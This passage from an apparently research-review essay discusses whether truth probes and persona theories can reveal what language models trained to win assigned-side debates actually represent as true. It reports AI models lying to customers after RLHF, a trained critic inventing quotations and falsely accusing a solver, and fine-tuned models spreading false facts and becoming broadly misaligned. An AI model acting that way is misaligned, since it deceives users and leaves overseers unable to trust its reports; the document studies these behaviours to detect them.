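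von Klinski and colleagues take the other side for practical reasons. They count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because the user sees the same false content either way. This makes most sense when the reader doesn't know about the role. In a debate, the judge knows that each side has an advocate but not which advocate is wrong, so the warning is real but incomplete.

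Changing what the debater knows about the judge could help show whether it is trying to influence the judge's beliefs. Smith and colleagues contrast a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent is likely to think. A debater that drops its argument about snow after learning that the judge has a map is behaving more like the poker player. But an honest barrister would adapt to the judge too, so this test can show that a debater is strategic without showing that it is dishonest.

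Relying on a deception probe alone is risky because such probes are known to raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe built from the original prompt pair flagged many harmless examples of fiction. An assigned debater is also playing a role, so such a probe could flag the Rome side as readily as the New York side. Probes built from other prompt pairs may have less of this problem. The researchers also built control probes from prompts about harmless behaviour, including jokes and role-play, and the scores of these probes grouped together, apart from those of the deception probes.

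A more promising use is to look for fabricated evidence, which counts as deceptive on either view. A debater on the Rome side can invent a quotation from an atlas just as easily as its opponent can. For forgery, one of the 16 types of deception, Natarajan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on generated examples in Gemma 2 9B. A researcher could test the probe in debates by comparing its scores on real and invented quotations from debaters on the same side, so that differences in the assigned answer or its truth couldn't explain the result.

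## Tracking the truth signal through training to argue

Unlike a debate prompt, training on thousands of debates can affect every later conversation. To find out how this affects the truth signal, researchers have to measure the signal the same way at several points in training. No such study seems to exist for models trained to debate. The closest evidence comes from models trained in other ways to say false things, so any conclusion drawn from it about debate training is an inference.

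### What debate training has rewarded

The clearest example of training with assigned sides is still *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, from 2024. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. Then the model debated itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two speeches for the same side of the same question, and each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two rewards, the training aimed for the model to prefer the first speech with probability

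*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the judge is 60% confident after one speech and 40% confident after the other, the target is an 80% preference for the first.

A speech for New York therefore never competes with a speech for Rome. The reward neither penalises the model for defending the false answer nor directly encourages it to believe that answer.

After self-play, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant. It quoted less as training went on, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. An accurate reading of the story is more useful to a debater that looks for evidence than to a consultant that repeats itself, so the two kinds of training might affect the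 truth signal differently.

Newer training runs use reinforcement learning on much stronger models. Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. They didn't assign the critic a side, but the reward had a similar effect to assigning it one. Even when the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it went from conceding often early in training to conceding rarely by the end. With a weakened judge, it also invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

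When the researchers told the solver to give false answers, it did so at first, sometimes saying that it was supposed to. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because it could win more easily with correct solutions. In a separate run, the researchers trained the critic on answer labels, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. The critic that objects to nearly everything may therefore have the same ability, but nobody has checked its activations.

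### A checkpoint study

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. A researcher studying debate training would save one before training, one after the model has learned to imitate debates, and several during self-play. The researcher would test every checkpoint on the same claims, all of which the starting model consistently accepted or rejected when asked neutrally. The training debates should leave out half of these claims. If the truth signal changes only on the half used in training, the model has probably learned something about those claims.

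At each checkpoint, the researcher would take these readings:

- **Neutral answers:** the model answers each question in a new conversation, once in its own words and once as a multiple-choice question, which gives a probability for each option.
- **A frozen probe:** the starting model's truth probe, at the same layer.
- **A refitted probe:** fitted on the same statements, possibly at a different layer (chosen on separate statements) in case the signal has moved.
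- **Both probes in a debate:** the model argues each question from both sides, and the researcher adds the two competing claims in fixed wording, before the first speech and again after the last.

Both probes need mixed fitting, or they may follow the assigned answer instead of the truth.

Any training can worsen a frozen probe's performance, so the main control is a second copy of the starting model that trains for equally long on the same questions but argues only the true sides. Suppose the probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in the model that argues both sides, and to 0.84 in the control. Then 0.11 of the 0.15 drop also occurs without arguing for false answers. Only the remaining 0.04 could be due to arguing the false sides, and the researcher would need several training runs of each kind to know whether so small a difference is real.

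This control is imperfect because its assigned answer is always true, so it could learn to treat an assignment as evidence of truth. The other model has no reason to learn this. A third copy trained on an unrelated writing task would show how far the probe drifts without debate training.

### What each outcome would look like

The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of change. "High" means that the AUROC stays near its starting value.

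| Outcome | Neutral answers | Frozen probe, neutral question | Refitted probe, neutral question | Probes in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Depend less on the truth | High | High | Both high |
| Rotation | Correct | Falls | High | Frozen falls, refitted high |
| Erosion | Less accurate | Falls | Falls | Both fall |
| Revised belief | False on the affected claims | Below 0.5 on those claims | Below 0.5 on those claims | Below 0.5 on those claims |
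| Change confined to the debate prompt | Correct | High | High | Frozen falls, refitted may fall too |

In an assigned debate, the model's assertions are independent of the truth even before training, so decoupling can only be detected in the neutral answers or in debates where the model can choose its side. If the neutral answers stay correct and the accuracy of all the probes stays high, training has changed how well the model argues but not what it represents as true.

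To detect a revised belief, the researcher has to fit the new probe on claims that training did not affect, then test it on the affected ones. Suppose the model has come to represent New York as farther north than Rome. A probe fitted on unaffected claims will score the New York claim high, which counts as an error against the answer key. If the fitting data include the New York claim labelled "false", the probe may learn the exception, and the researcher may miss the change.

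Erosion of the truth signal should also make the neutral answers worse. If both probes fail but the model still answers correctly, the information must be somewhere in the network, and the probes are probably too simple or reading from the wrong place.

### Comparing scores across checkpoints

AUROC describes a whole set of claims. To follow one claim, such as the one about New York, a researcher needs its score, but raw scores from different checkpoints aren't comparable. Training can shift all the scores or spread them out. A calibrated score corrects for this by placing the claim between ordinary true and false statements:

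calibrated score = (*s* − *m*_F) / (*m*_T − *m*_F)

Here *s* is the claim's raw score, and *m*_F and *m*_T are the mean scores of known false and true statements at the same checkpoint. A calibrated score of 0 matches the average false statement, and 1 matches the average true one.

Suppose the New York claim scores −1.6 before training, when the means for false and true claims are −2 and 2. Its calibrated score is 0.4/4 = 0.10. After training, it scores −1.2 and the means are −3 and 3, so its calibrated score is 1.8/6 = 0.30. The claim has moved towards "true" by a fifth of the distance between the means. If training had only multiplied every score by 1.5, the claim would have scored −2.4, which looks more false than −1.6, but its calibrated score would still be 0.10.

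In general, if training turns every score *s* into *as* + *c*, the *c* cancels in both differences and the *a* cancels in the division. This cancellation can hide a reversal. If the means swap to 2 for false statements and −2 for true ones, a claim at 1.6 gets (1.6 − 2)/(−2 − 2) = 0.10, just as before. The score also becomes unstable when the two means are close together. The researcher should therefore always report the gap *m*_T − *m*_F, with its sign, next to the calibrated score.

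The reference statements should appear in the same context as the claim, because means from a neutral conversation won't correct for a shift caused by a long debate. The statements should also concern facts outside the training debates. Otherwise, training could move both ends of the scale along with the claim.

### When assertions stop following beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured something close to decoupling, using answers instead of activations. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely a model's assertions follow its beliefs:

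BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

The belief for each statement is the probability that the model gives, in a multiple-choice question, to the statement being true. The average belief is μ₁ for statements the model asserts and μ₀ for those it denies. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and *q* is the share of statements the model asserts. The correlation between belief and assertion is *r*.

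An index of 0 means assertions follow beliefs perfectly, and 1 means they are unrelated. A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes also gets 0, because its correlation is −1. Liang and colleagues therefore check the sign of *r* to tell honesty from systematic lying.

Their main test used a simulated shop. A customer asks about a feature, such as an OLED display, and the assistant can see whether the cheapest product has it. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

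| What the assistant could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% CI 0.216 to 0.355). The model's multiple-choice beliefs changed less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

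This is good evidence that reward can make a model's assertions differ from the answers it would give in another format. It is weaker evidence about internal representations, because multiple-choice probabilities are still outputs. The relevant fact was also in the prompt, so the model only had to read it.

The same researchers report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in a different test, but these are harder to interpret. That test used only scenarios in which the truth was unfavourable, so the models' beliefs may have varied little, and correlations tend to be weak when one quantity barely varies.

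The index also depends on explicit claims, so it can miss a misleading argument made of true statements. Such arguments became more common in the shop after RLHF, and the estimated harm they did to the customer nearly doubled.

### Why assigned sides break the index

Randomly assigning sides pushes the Bullshit Index towards 1 regardless of the model. Suppose a model gives two claims a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. When asked neutrally, it asserts the first two and denies the others, so μ₁ = 0.9, μ₀ = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5. The correlation is (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1, and the index is 0.

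Now a researcher assigns the same model to assert one claim of each kind and deny the rest. Both averages become 0.5, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1, though only the assignment has changed.

A model that becomes more obedient can then look increasingly indifferent to truth. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Suppose our model refuses 40% of the assignments that contradict its beliefs and states its own view instead. It will assert 70% of the claims it believes and 30% of those it doesn't, which gives a correlation of 0.4 and an index of 0.6. If training teaches it never to concede, the index rises to 1 even if its beliefs and neutral answers don't change.

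A checkpoint study should therefore compute the index from neutral questions, or from debates like those of Elasky and colleagues, where each participant chooses its own position. Debates need care if training rewards one position, because a critic that rejects every solution makes *q* equal to 0 and leaves the correlation undefined.

### Training on answers the model disbelieves

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the proposed design, though it involves no debating. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote the answers itself and then rewrote them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For example, the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid is at the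 lowest level, and the claim that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico is at the highest.

They then asked the fine-tuned models unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. The same thing happened here, although the training answers were harmless. In mathematics, the share of misaligned replies rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the starting model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so damage to their abilities is an unlikely explanation.

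After training, three ways of reading what the model took to be true no longer agreed:

- **Written answers** to new questions were about as wrong as the training data.
- **Multiple-choice probabilities** still favoured the true answers.
- **A truth probe** found it harder to separate true answers from wrong ones of the kind used in training, and more so the wronger they were.

The multiple-choice results show that the model could still pick out the truth after it stopped writing it, which rules out a complete loss of the facts and fits decoupling. The weaker probe reading suggests that the activations also changed, through either rotation or partial erosion. Using both a frozen and a refitted probe at each level of wrongness would help distinguish the two. Because the written and multiple-choice answers disagreed, a checkpoint study should include both.

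Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning changed the models' personas, using eight persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits. They measured how far each fine-tuned model had shifted along these directions as it answered 50 neutral questions. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) shifted the most, and the shifts were larger when the training data was more wrong.

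Some of this drift may not reflect a change in the model's character. When the researchers ran the training data through the model before fine-tuning, scores on the same three traits were already higher for text that was more wrong. The vectors evidently respond to false content, so a fine-tuned model could score higher on dishonesty partly because its answers are wrong. Its misaligned replies to unrelated questions are better evidence of a broad change.

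### One false fact, taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, for example by training models to say that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. They used 12 facts that the starting model clearly represented as true, and produced two sets of false training answers for each. For the "instructed" set, they told a model to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never to admit that it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only ordinary questions and false answers.

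Both sets taught the models to state the false fact. To see whether the true one survived underneath, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true version − mean score of false version) / *d*

where *d* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive result means that the model still represents the true version as truer. The top of this fraction is also what remains when one subtracts the false version's calibrated score from the true version's, but there the divisor is *m*_T − *m*_F. The difference matters if training weakens the probe on every subject. Surviving belief could then fall for a fact that has kept its place between ordinary true and false statements, while the calibrated difference would stay the same.

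Models trained on the instructed answers were more misaligned when more of their belief in the true fact survived. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Training on the immersive answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most of the resulting models had a surviving belief below zero.

In the outcome table's terms, the instructed answers mostly produced decoupling and the immersive ones mostly produced a revised belief. The models said the same false thing in both cases, so only the probe could distinguish them. In this experiment, the models that still represented the truth while denying it behaved worst elsewhere, so a surviving truth signal should not be taken as reassuring.

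The experiment doesn't prove that the conflict between belief and assertion causes the misalignment, because it used only 12 facts and the two sets of answers also differed in wording. A simple classifier that counted words told them apart 89% of the time, although it did much worse on a fact it had not seen. The researchers also couldn't predict the harm from the data alone. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of it, and the two sets were similar along most of the persona vectors.

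### Any fine-tuning leaves a fingerprint

A probe can also appear to detect dishonesty when it has only learned to tell two models apart. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five small models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. In four of the five models, the AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers.

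Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes separated these two copies nearly as well, at 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace in the activations whatever the data contain. The direction of this trace was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the honest and dishonest copies, which suggests that the honest-dishonest direction reflects more than the trace. But Zolfaghari states that the study does not test whether the models still track the truth.

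The honest–dishonest probes worked almost perfectly on a different set of exam questions in four of the models, yet scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend on wording. However, the fine-tuned copies in the rewording test may have been trained with different settings from the copies in the main experiment. If the probes had learned to recognise particular copies, that difference could also explain the low scores.

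In a checkpoint study, the researcher can keep this fingerprint out of a refitted probe by taking all its true and false statements from the same checkpoint. Both sets then carry the fingerprint, so the probe can't use it to separate them. Taking the true statements from the starting model and the false ones from the debate-trained model would repeat the problem. The fingerprint of training may still shift a frozen probe's scores, which is another reason to train a control.

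### Learning to accept what the prompt asserts

Debate training might instead teach a model to treat whatever answer appears in its assignment as true. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a similar effect on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents such as news articles and textbook passages. A tag before each document stated a fact, usually a false one, and the document treated it as true. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source.

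On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. None of the test facts had appeared in training, so the model had learned a general rule about the tag. It was less firm when a user challenged it.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a middle-layer activation makes the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among them. In the original model, these words were much more common when it processed a false fact than when its prompt contained no fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare for a false fact in the tag as for a true one.

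This looks like a change of representation, but the lens only counts words, and a model could represent a claim as false without moving towards any of them. The researchers had also fitted the lens on the original model, so the count could have fallen because training rotated the representations. That explanation is less likely because when they trained a separate model on documents about a single false fact, the same lens still picked up its rejection of other false facts.

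They then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag, and it acted on the false facts even more often without citing them. They caution that the model may only have learned not to mention its source. Passing a test is generally weaker evidence when a model has been trained to pass it.

For debate research, the most useful result is that more aggressive training can spread a change beyond one kind of prompt. At the learning rate that Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model accepted the false facts only with the tag. At two higher rates, it started to accept them without the tag as well. The model behaves the same with the tag in either case, so only the neutral questions can reveal whether the change has spread.

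### Where debate training differs

These experiments all taught models to assert false things, but debate training could have milder effects because a debater sees its assignment throughout training. It can learn a narrower rule, to defend whichever side the prompt names. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instruction to answer falsely before training, so their models learned to give false answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also mention inoculation prompting, a related technique in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model shows less of it later. This can reduce misalignment from harmful data, but nobody has tested it on false facts.

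A debater trained on both sides argues for the truth half the time. This training does little to teach it that an assigned answer is true, because the same question also appears with the opposite answer assigned. Training on the tagged facts differed because every document agreed with its tag.

Most likely, truth stays readable on neutral questions and most of the change appears inside the debate prompt. But the evidence is indirect, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, while the newer debate runs use reinforcement learning, which Kenton and colleagues found could override the prompt. A critic that has learned to object even when its instructions tell it to agree might also do so in conversations that involve no debate.

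A first test could be small, because Arnesen and colleagues' debaters started from an open model with 8 billion parameters. A researcher could repeat the training and record activations along the way. The prediction would fail if the refitted probe's performance on neutral questions dropped clearly more in the model that argued both sides than in the model that argued only the true side.

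## Judging whether the model's persona has changed

If a refitted probe still separates true from false after debate training, the model still represents facts such as Rome being farther north than New York. But the training could have changed its persona, making it more likely to lie even when nobody has assigned it a side. A researcher needs a theory of how training shapes a persona to judge whether this has happened.

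### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, because predicting text by and about people requires modelling those people. In this account, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the AI system behaves.

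The persona selection model describes this refinement as updating on evidence. Each training episode has an input *x* and an output *y*, and it adds weight to characters who would plausibly answer *x* with *y*. For a character *c*, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

A model trained to use archaic bird names also began to claim that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century, so the training made the model more likely to adopt a 19th-century persona.

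Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated tasks, in the same way. One example is a model trained to write insecure code. Someone who inserts security holes nobody asked for is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than a helpful assistant is, so the training shifts the model towards malicious or sarcastic characters.

In a comment thread on the persona selection model, a reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, because most people who write insecure code are merely careless and a model that stayed well behaved would have fitted that pattern. An author replied that the training examples looked deliberately harmful and that nobody could reinterpret the bird names this way. The reader disputed the first point, conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for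 predictions made in advance. The request is fair, and debate training is a good setting for making such predictions.

### Three characters who could win debates

A model that wins debates from assigned positions might have the persona of a skilled performer who knows the facts and argues either side on request, an indifferent speaker who says whatever wins, or a believer who holds the assigned view.

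Suppose the performer and the indifferent speaker each write a winning speech 90% of the time for either city, while a believer in New York writes one 90% of the time for New York and 10% of the time for Rome. The probability of two winning speeches, one for each city, is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the performer and the indifferent speaker, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the believer. Training on both sides therefore counts heavily against a fixed false belief. It doesn't help distinguish the performer from the indifferent speaker, or count against a more pliable believer who sincerely adopts whichever side the prompt names.

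The wording of the prompt also matters. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. A prompt that openly assigns the model to argue for New York resembles the play. But Marks and colleagues also predict that training a model to answer untruthfully, rather than decline, when a user asks for its confidential system prompt would make the Assistant more willing to lie.

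Inventing a quotation is more like lying than acting, because the assignment didn't ask for it. If the performer would invent a quotation in 1% of speeches and the indifferent speaker in 20%, each rewarded fabrication multiplies the odds that the model is the indifferent speaker rather than the performer by 20. By this reasoning, when the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained invented quotations for a weak judge, that was a worse sign than a debater arguing for wrong answers on request.

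The table gives the patterns one would expect from each character. They are untested on debate-trained models.

| Measurement after training | Skilled performer | Indifferent speaker | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, neutral question | Favours Rome | Favours Rome | Favours New York |
| Neutral answer | Rome | Rome, unless New York pays | New York |
| Challenge after the role ends | Drops the false claim | Says what suits the listener | Defends it |
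| Related question | Reasons from the truth | Depends on what is at stake | Reasons from the false claim |
| Invented evidence | Rare | Common when it helps | Rare |

Probing can't distinguish a model that is playing an assigned role from one that is indifferent to the truth, since both need access to the facts. They can only be distinguished by how they behave when nobody has assigned them a side.

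Even the believer's column is uncertain, because a persona could sincerely believe a false claim without changing the truth signal. Marks and colleagues discuss a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know the real figure and have made the character wrong on purpose. If a language model resembles an author, a truth probe may detect what the network represents about the world, even when the character the model is writing believes something else.

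The theory may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues describe how training could create a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to what earns reward. In a debate-trained model, the router might select whichever character is most likely to persuade the judge, even though none of them cares about winning. Measuring the traits of any one character would then miss the change.

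### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, published by Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black in June 2026, is the most direct test of whether adopting a character changes what a model represents as true. They chose ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, because these characters' false beliefs are on record. They mainly compare false claims the character would have accepted (*era-believed*) with false claims the character would have rejected (*era-false*). For Darwin, an era-believed claim is that light travels through a luminiferous aether, and an era-false claim is that the Sun orbits the Earth.

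The two kinds of statement cover matching topics, with 120 of each per character. A change that made all falsehoods look truer would affect both kinds, but a move towards Darwin's worldview should have a larger effect on the claims that people believed in his era.

The researchers changed Llama 3.3 70B in five ways, and repeated the main tests on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
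- **Examples in context:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers in character.
- **Open Character Training:** a longer process that starts from a short "constitution" setting out the character's voice and worldview. The model learns to prefer replies that follow it over its own out-of-character replies, then trains on self-descriptions written in character.
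- **Emergent misalignment:** training on bad medical advice, with no historical character. Afterwards, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

Most of these methods got Llama to play the character. It identified itself as the character in 100% of replies with the system prompt and 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, but only 50.4% with 32 examples in context.

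Sturgeon and colleagues then measured how far claims moved on the calibrated scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also put each claim in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama after the three kinds of training:

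| Training | Truth-probe lift | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned characters mostly behaved like performers. In an example from the researchers' summary, the fine-tuned Darwin first asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it answers, still in character, that it is not a physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The fine-tuned characters didn't give way on everything, since they defended 64.9% of the claims that are true today and were also accepted in their era.

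Open Character Training changed the model more deeply. Besides defending the character's false beliefs, the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

### What the three lifts compare

The lifts in the table measure slightly different things. The +0.05 is the change in the score of era-believed claims. The +0.124, measured at layer 30, is how much more the scores of era-believed claims rose than those of era-false claims. The +0.28 was measured at layer 56 on claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

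At layer 56, the gap is +0.201 for Open Character Training and essentially zero for persona fine-tuning. Layer 56 gives a better comparison than layers 24 to 30 because the original probe, which the researchers fitted on plain text, did no better than chance at those earlier layers in chat format. At layer 56, it ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in the same format.

Some of the atrocity claims are value judgements, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader. A model with altered values might score these higher without changing its view of any fact. But scores for outright denials, such as that the Holocaust was a fabrication, rose about as much (+0.29, compared with +0.27 for praise like the Hitler claim). Scores for ordinary false facts rose by only +0.01, so the model could still tell true from false in general.

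The defence rates need more cautious interpretation. The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including simple errors about capitals, even though the probe scores for those errors had barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test partly measures a general rigidity. This rigidity isn't plain stubbornness, because the misaligned Llama defended only 35% of true statements.

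Debate training makes a model's beliefs harder to judge because it rewards the model for never conceding. A model that still defends its assigned false answer after the debate may believe it, or may only be in the habit of not conceding. To tell which, the researcher should run the same challenge on true claims and on false claims that the model never debated.

Emergent misalignment also differs from persona fine-tuning in the amount of training. To check whether this mattered, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples and the same settings as in the bad medical advice training. Lovelace's false beliefs rose by 0.17, and the model defended 3.3% of them. In the model trained on bad medical advice, atrocity claims rose by 0.44, and the model defended 45.8% of them. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference,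 but the type of claim might.

Emergent misalignment is itself an unreliable measure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and sound financial advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 sound examples and then to resist further training on risky advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. A sudden turn in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, also didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. A debate study should therefore match the length and style of speeches in its control, because researchers may otherwise mistake a change in style for a change in persona.

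### Rotated directions and frozen probes

For each fine-tuned model, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new truth probe and compared its direction with the original's. At layer 56, the average cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning (about 0.97 at layer 30), 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. Training a historical character therefore rotated the direction more than training that made the model malicious, so the size of the rotation is a poor guide to how bad the new persona is.

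A refitted probe could create an apparent shift by pointing in a new direction, so the researchers also used frozen probes. For emergent misalignment, the frozen probe gave a larger lift on atrocity denial (+0.48) than the refitted probe did (+0.29), so the claims had evidently moved along the original truth direction.

For Open Character Training, the gap fell from +0.201 to +0.04. The researchers attribute the drop to calibration, because the gap rose to +0.39 when they kept the old direction but recomputed the averages for true and false statements in the trained model. But the era-believed and era-false claims started at about the same level, so a tenfold rise implies that true and false statements are now only about a tenth as far apart along the old direction. Dividing by such a small distance inflates any difference, which makes the +0.39 less reassuring.

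A more convincing check tested whether the refitted probe had merely learned to separate era-believed from era-false claims. When the researchers removed the direction that separates them, 61% of the gap at layer 56 remained. There is weaker evidence that the scores of modern truths fell, because the drop appeared only with refitted probes, although the model's denials are consistent with it.

Truth probes may not track belief. Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that they fitted their probes on simple facts, while the claims believed in a given era are falsehoods that sound plausible.

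The network can apparently represent what Darwin would accept separately from what is true, as an author can for a character. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false claims with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). For debate, one could fit a second probe for what the advocate would endorse and check whether training brings it closer to the truth probe.

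### Why prompts and conversations gave different results

When Sturgeon and colleagues used a system prompt to give Llama the persona of Darwin, the truth signal stayed largely in place. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a few turns of conversation reversed the signal. Despite these different results, both teams conclude that the model was playing a role, Sturgeon and colleagues because the signal held steady and Lampinen and colleagues because it switched back and forth with the role. If both results count as role-play, the truth signal alone can't show whether a model is playing a role.

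Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. All of these explanations are untested.

Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only on questions about the subject of the conversation, not on general science questions. A prompt introducing Darwin doesn't mention the aether, so his beliefs about it may not have reversed either. If so, the two studies don't conflict.

**Conversation history.** In the consciousness and chakras conversations, the assistant had spent several turns asserting views on the topic. Some of the historical characters also had up to 32 earlier exchanges, but these were about the characters' lives. The crucial factor might be whether the model has already committed to the claim, as a debater always has, rather than how much text precedes it.

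**Token position.** Sturgeon and colleagues read the model's representations at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read them at a "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply. The model's persona speaks in the reply but not in the user's message. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the assistant's turn, so the speaker alone probably doesn't explain why the two papers' results differ. The difference between a full statement and a one-word answer might explain it.

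**Probe training.** Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probes on a mix of examples that included opposite-day ones, while the other team used only plain statements. This difference looks like the weakest explanation, because mixed fitting should have made the readings steadier.

The choice of score also makes the results look further apart than they are. At layer 30, in the probe's raw units, the Darwin-style prompts lowered claims that are true today and were accepted at the time by 1.61, era-false claims by 1.88 and era-believed claims by only 0.91. The true claims therefore lost 0.70 of their lead over the character's false beliefs. A factuality margin would register that loss, while the absolute score of the false beliefs actually fell. (The probe is unreliable in chat format at this layer, so the figures are only a hint.)

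One experiment could test most of this. A model playing Darwin would defend the aether against a modern physicist for several turns. The researcher would then use both kinds of probe to score the aether claim and another Victorian error that never came up, each at the end of a statement and at a one-word answer. If only the aether score reversed, and it did so with both probes and at both positions, the likely cause would be topic and conversation history. If both scores reversed, but only at the one-word answer, the likely cause would be token position.

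The topic and the conversation history together seem the most likely explanation, because the readings in the scripted argument about consciousness swung each time the speaker changed. If that is right, a debater's truth signal should be least reliable on the claim it is defending.

### Inferring character from a truth signal

A model with a stable truth signal can still have a dishonest persona. For example, a liar who wants to keep a judge from thinking about latitude has to know what the latitudes are. In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, misalignment rose with how much belief in the true fact remained, which suggests that a stable truth signal could even be evidence of a dishonest persona.

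The strength of the surviving belief isn't enough to predict how misaligned a model will be, either. At the same level of surviving belief, models that had learned from answers written on instruction tended to be more misaligned than those that had learned from a coherent false world. One of the 12 facts, about Pluto, also produced more misalignment than the strength of the surviving belief would suggest.

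A change in the truth signal is as ambiguous as no change. The truth direction may have rotated, as in Open Character Training, or a conversation may have changed the reading only while the conversation lasts. Even a real change in what the model represents as true can be interpreted in different ways.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that atrocity claims looked truer in more misaligned models. The increase was 0.28 in the Llama with 6% misaligned answers and 0.51 in one with 38%, although part of the larger increase came from a general shift that also raised the scores of control statements. This seems to conflict with the link between misalignment and surviving belief.

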